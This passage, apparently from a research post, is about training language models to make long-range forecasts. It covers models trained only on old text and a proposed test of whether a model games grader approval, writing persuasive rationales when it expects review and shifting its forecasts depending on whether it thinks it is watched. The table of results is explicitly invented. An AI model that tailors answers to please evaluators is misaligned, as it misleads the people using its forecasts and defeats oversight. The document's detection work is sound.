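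The model got worse on the simplest check, which tests whether its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Its average inconsistency was about as large as giving 50% to an event and 70% to its opposite before training, and 50% and 74% after. The mix of training questions is a more likely cause than an attempt to impress a grader, because the reward came from outcomes. About 52,000 questions required the model to name an answer and say how sure it was, while only about 2,000 were yes-or-no questions like those in the checks.

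The overall improvement is weak evidence that training on short questions helps with long ones. Something the model learned did carry over to questions years away. But forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, and even a model trained only to satisfy its reader could learn to avoid contradictions.

### Models that have read only old text

To score ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years, a trainer needs a model that doesn't know what happened in the last ten years. Telling a modern model to forget those years doesn't work. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a study called *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if they didn't know what had happened.

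Developers can instead build a model that never learned the outcome. They collect text published before a chosen date, train a new model on that text alone, and then teach it to answer questions. They can ask a model with a 2005 cutoff about events in 2015 and score the answer immediately.

A few such models exist. ChronoGPT is a series of small models with a separate cutoff for each year from 1999, which its developers built for research in finance. Ranke-4B, a family of models for historians, has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Such models make very long horizons available, but they have serious limits:

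- **Little text.** Each Ranke-4B model trained on about 80 billion tokens, compared with about 36 trillion for Qwen3, or 450 times as many. Much old text also comes from scans full of errors.
- **Contamination.** A 1920 novel may carry a 1970 preface, and a website may have changed since the date it displays. Teaching the model to answer questions can also bring in modern knowledge if the examples come from a modern model.
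- **Weak reasoning.** A small model trained on little text may forecast badly at every horizon, so its failures on ten-year questions may say nothing about larger models.
- **Few separate histories.** Nearly every 20-year question from 1930 depends on the Depression and the Second World War, so thousands of questions may count as only a few.

The people who write the questions also know what happened, so they might ask a 1999 model about mobile phones and forget the many technologies that failed. Taking the questions from old almanacs, or from statistics that governments have published every year, would reduce this problem.

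*Vintage Large Language Models* points out that training on text teaches a model to imitate the text, not to say true things. Developers therefore also need good examples of the reasoning or predictions they want. For forecasting, outcomes can supply some of these examples. A developer could take a model whose training text ends in 2005, train it on questions from 2006 and 2007 that resolve within a few months, and then ask it about 2017. Comparing its ten-year forecasts before and after this training would measure how far short-range skill carries over. This might be informative even with a model much weaker than current ones.

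### A proposed test

A trainer can look for the habit of impressing readers more directly, by changing what the model expects to happen to its answer. The following design is a proposal rather than an account of an experiment someone has run:

1. Write groups of similar questions with different horizons. For example, ask whether unemployment in a country will be above 6% in one month, six months, one year and two years.
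2. Ask each question in separate conversations with the same evidence. In half of them, tell the model that a reviewer will grade the answer today. In the other half, tell it that nobody will read the answer until the question resolves, and that its reward will then depend only on the Brier score.
3. Repeat each question several times under both instructions, since a model's answers vary anyway.
4. Have raters judge how convincing the rationales are, without seeing the probabilities or knowing which instruction the model received.
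5. Seal the forecasts so that they can't influence events and nobody can alter them.
6. When the questions resolve, compare Brier scores and ratings at each horizon.

To keep the second promise, the trainer must use the Brier scores as rewards when the outcomes arrive. In step 4, a program should also remove any probabilities from the rationale.

A model that has learned to predict should give much the same forecasts under both instructions. A model that predicts only when it expects a check should do so on short questions, but its answers should diverge on long ones. Its results might look like these invented numbers, with ratings from 1 to 5:

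| | Brier score, told of outcome | Brier score, told of reviewer | Rating, told of outcome | Rating, told of reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.15 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Two years | 0.21 | 0.24 | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The rise from 0.15 to 0.21 could mean that two-year questions are harder. Difficulty can't explain the difference between 0.21 and 0.24, because the questions are the same. If each event had a true chance of 30% and the model reported 30% when it expected an outcome, a gap of 0.03 would reach two standard errors after about 110 independent questions.

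The trainer can get a first result on the first day by comparing the forecasts made under the different instructions. The same model with the same evidence should give an event the same probability under each, so a consistent difference is a warning. The trainer still has to wait two years for the outcomes to learn which set of forecasts is better.

If the instructions make no difference, the model may still have the habit. It may not believe the promise of a later reward, or it may have learned to write for a reviewer whenever it sees a distant date, whatever the prompt says about grading. A training experiment on past events would avoid relying on the model's beliefs. Suppose a developer has 16 months of events after a model's knowledge cutoff and trains three copies on questions that resolve in the first ten months:

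- Copy A receives outcome rewards on forecasts of up to one month, and an evaluator's approval on six-month forecasts.
- Copy B receives outcome rewards on both.
- Copy C receives outcome rewards on the one-month forecasts and no training on the longer ones.

The developer then tests all three on forecasts dated at the end of month ten that resolve in month 16. If C does nearly as well as B, skill at one-month forecasts carries over to six-month ones. If A does worse than C, approval has made long-range forecasts worse. Six months is still far short of five years, but the developer could use an old-text model to run the same experiment over ten years.

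### Signs of approval gaming and innocent explanations

Developers should worry most if rationales become more polished, detailed and confident as the horizon grows, even though the available evidence gets weaker, or if ratings of long-range forecasts rise from one version of a model to the next while accuracy stays flat. The second pattern is the stronger warning sign because developers can test every version on the same questions.

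Long questions are usually harder, so falling accuracy alone isn't a sign of approval gaming. How much harder they are is unclear. The Hindustan Times notes that weather forecasts become random after about 15 days. By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that someone who understood AI and economics well enough could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Without knowing the best possible score at each horizon, a developer can't tell from accuracy alone how much of a model's error was avoidable. Comparing the two instructions on the same questions avoids this problem.

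Rationales may also be longer at longer horizons because a two-year forecast can need more explanation than a one-month one. Raters tend to reward length, so their ratings could rise with the horizon even if training hasn't taught the model to please them. Setting the same word limit at every horizon would remove much of this effect.

Early results can also be misleading. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes in 2027, but usually not as no, so scoring the long questions in 2027 would favor a model that exaggerates the chance of dramatic events. As with training on past events, the developer should use only questions whose deadlines have passed.

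Finally, a model might work harder on every question if it is told that its forecasts will be scored. That instruction would then improve its forecasts at one month as well as at two years. If the model is gaming approval on long questions, the improvement should instead grow with the horizon, so the test needs short questions even though their outcomes are already easy to train on.
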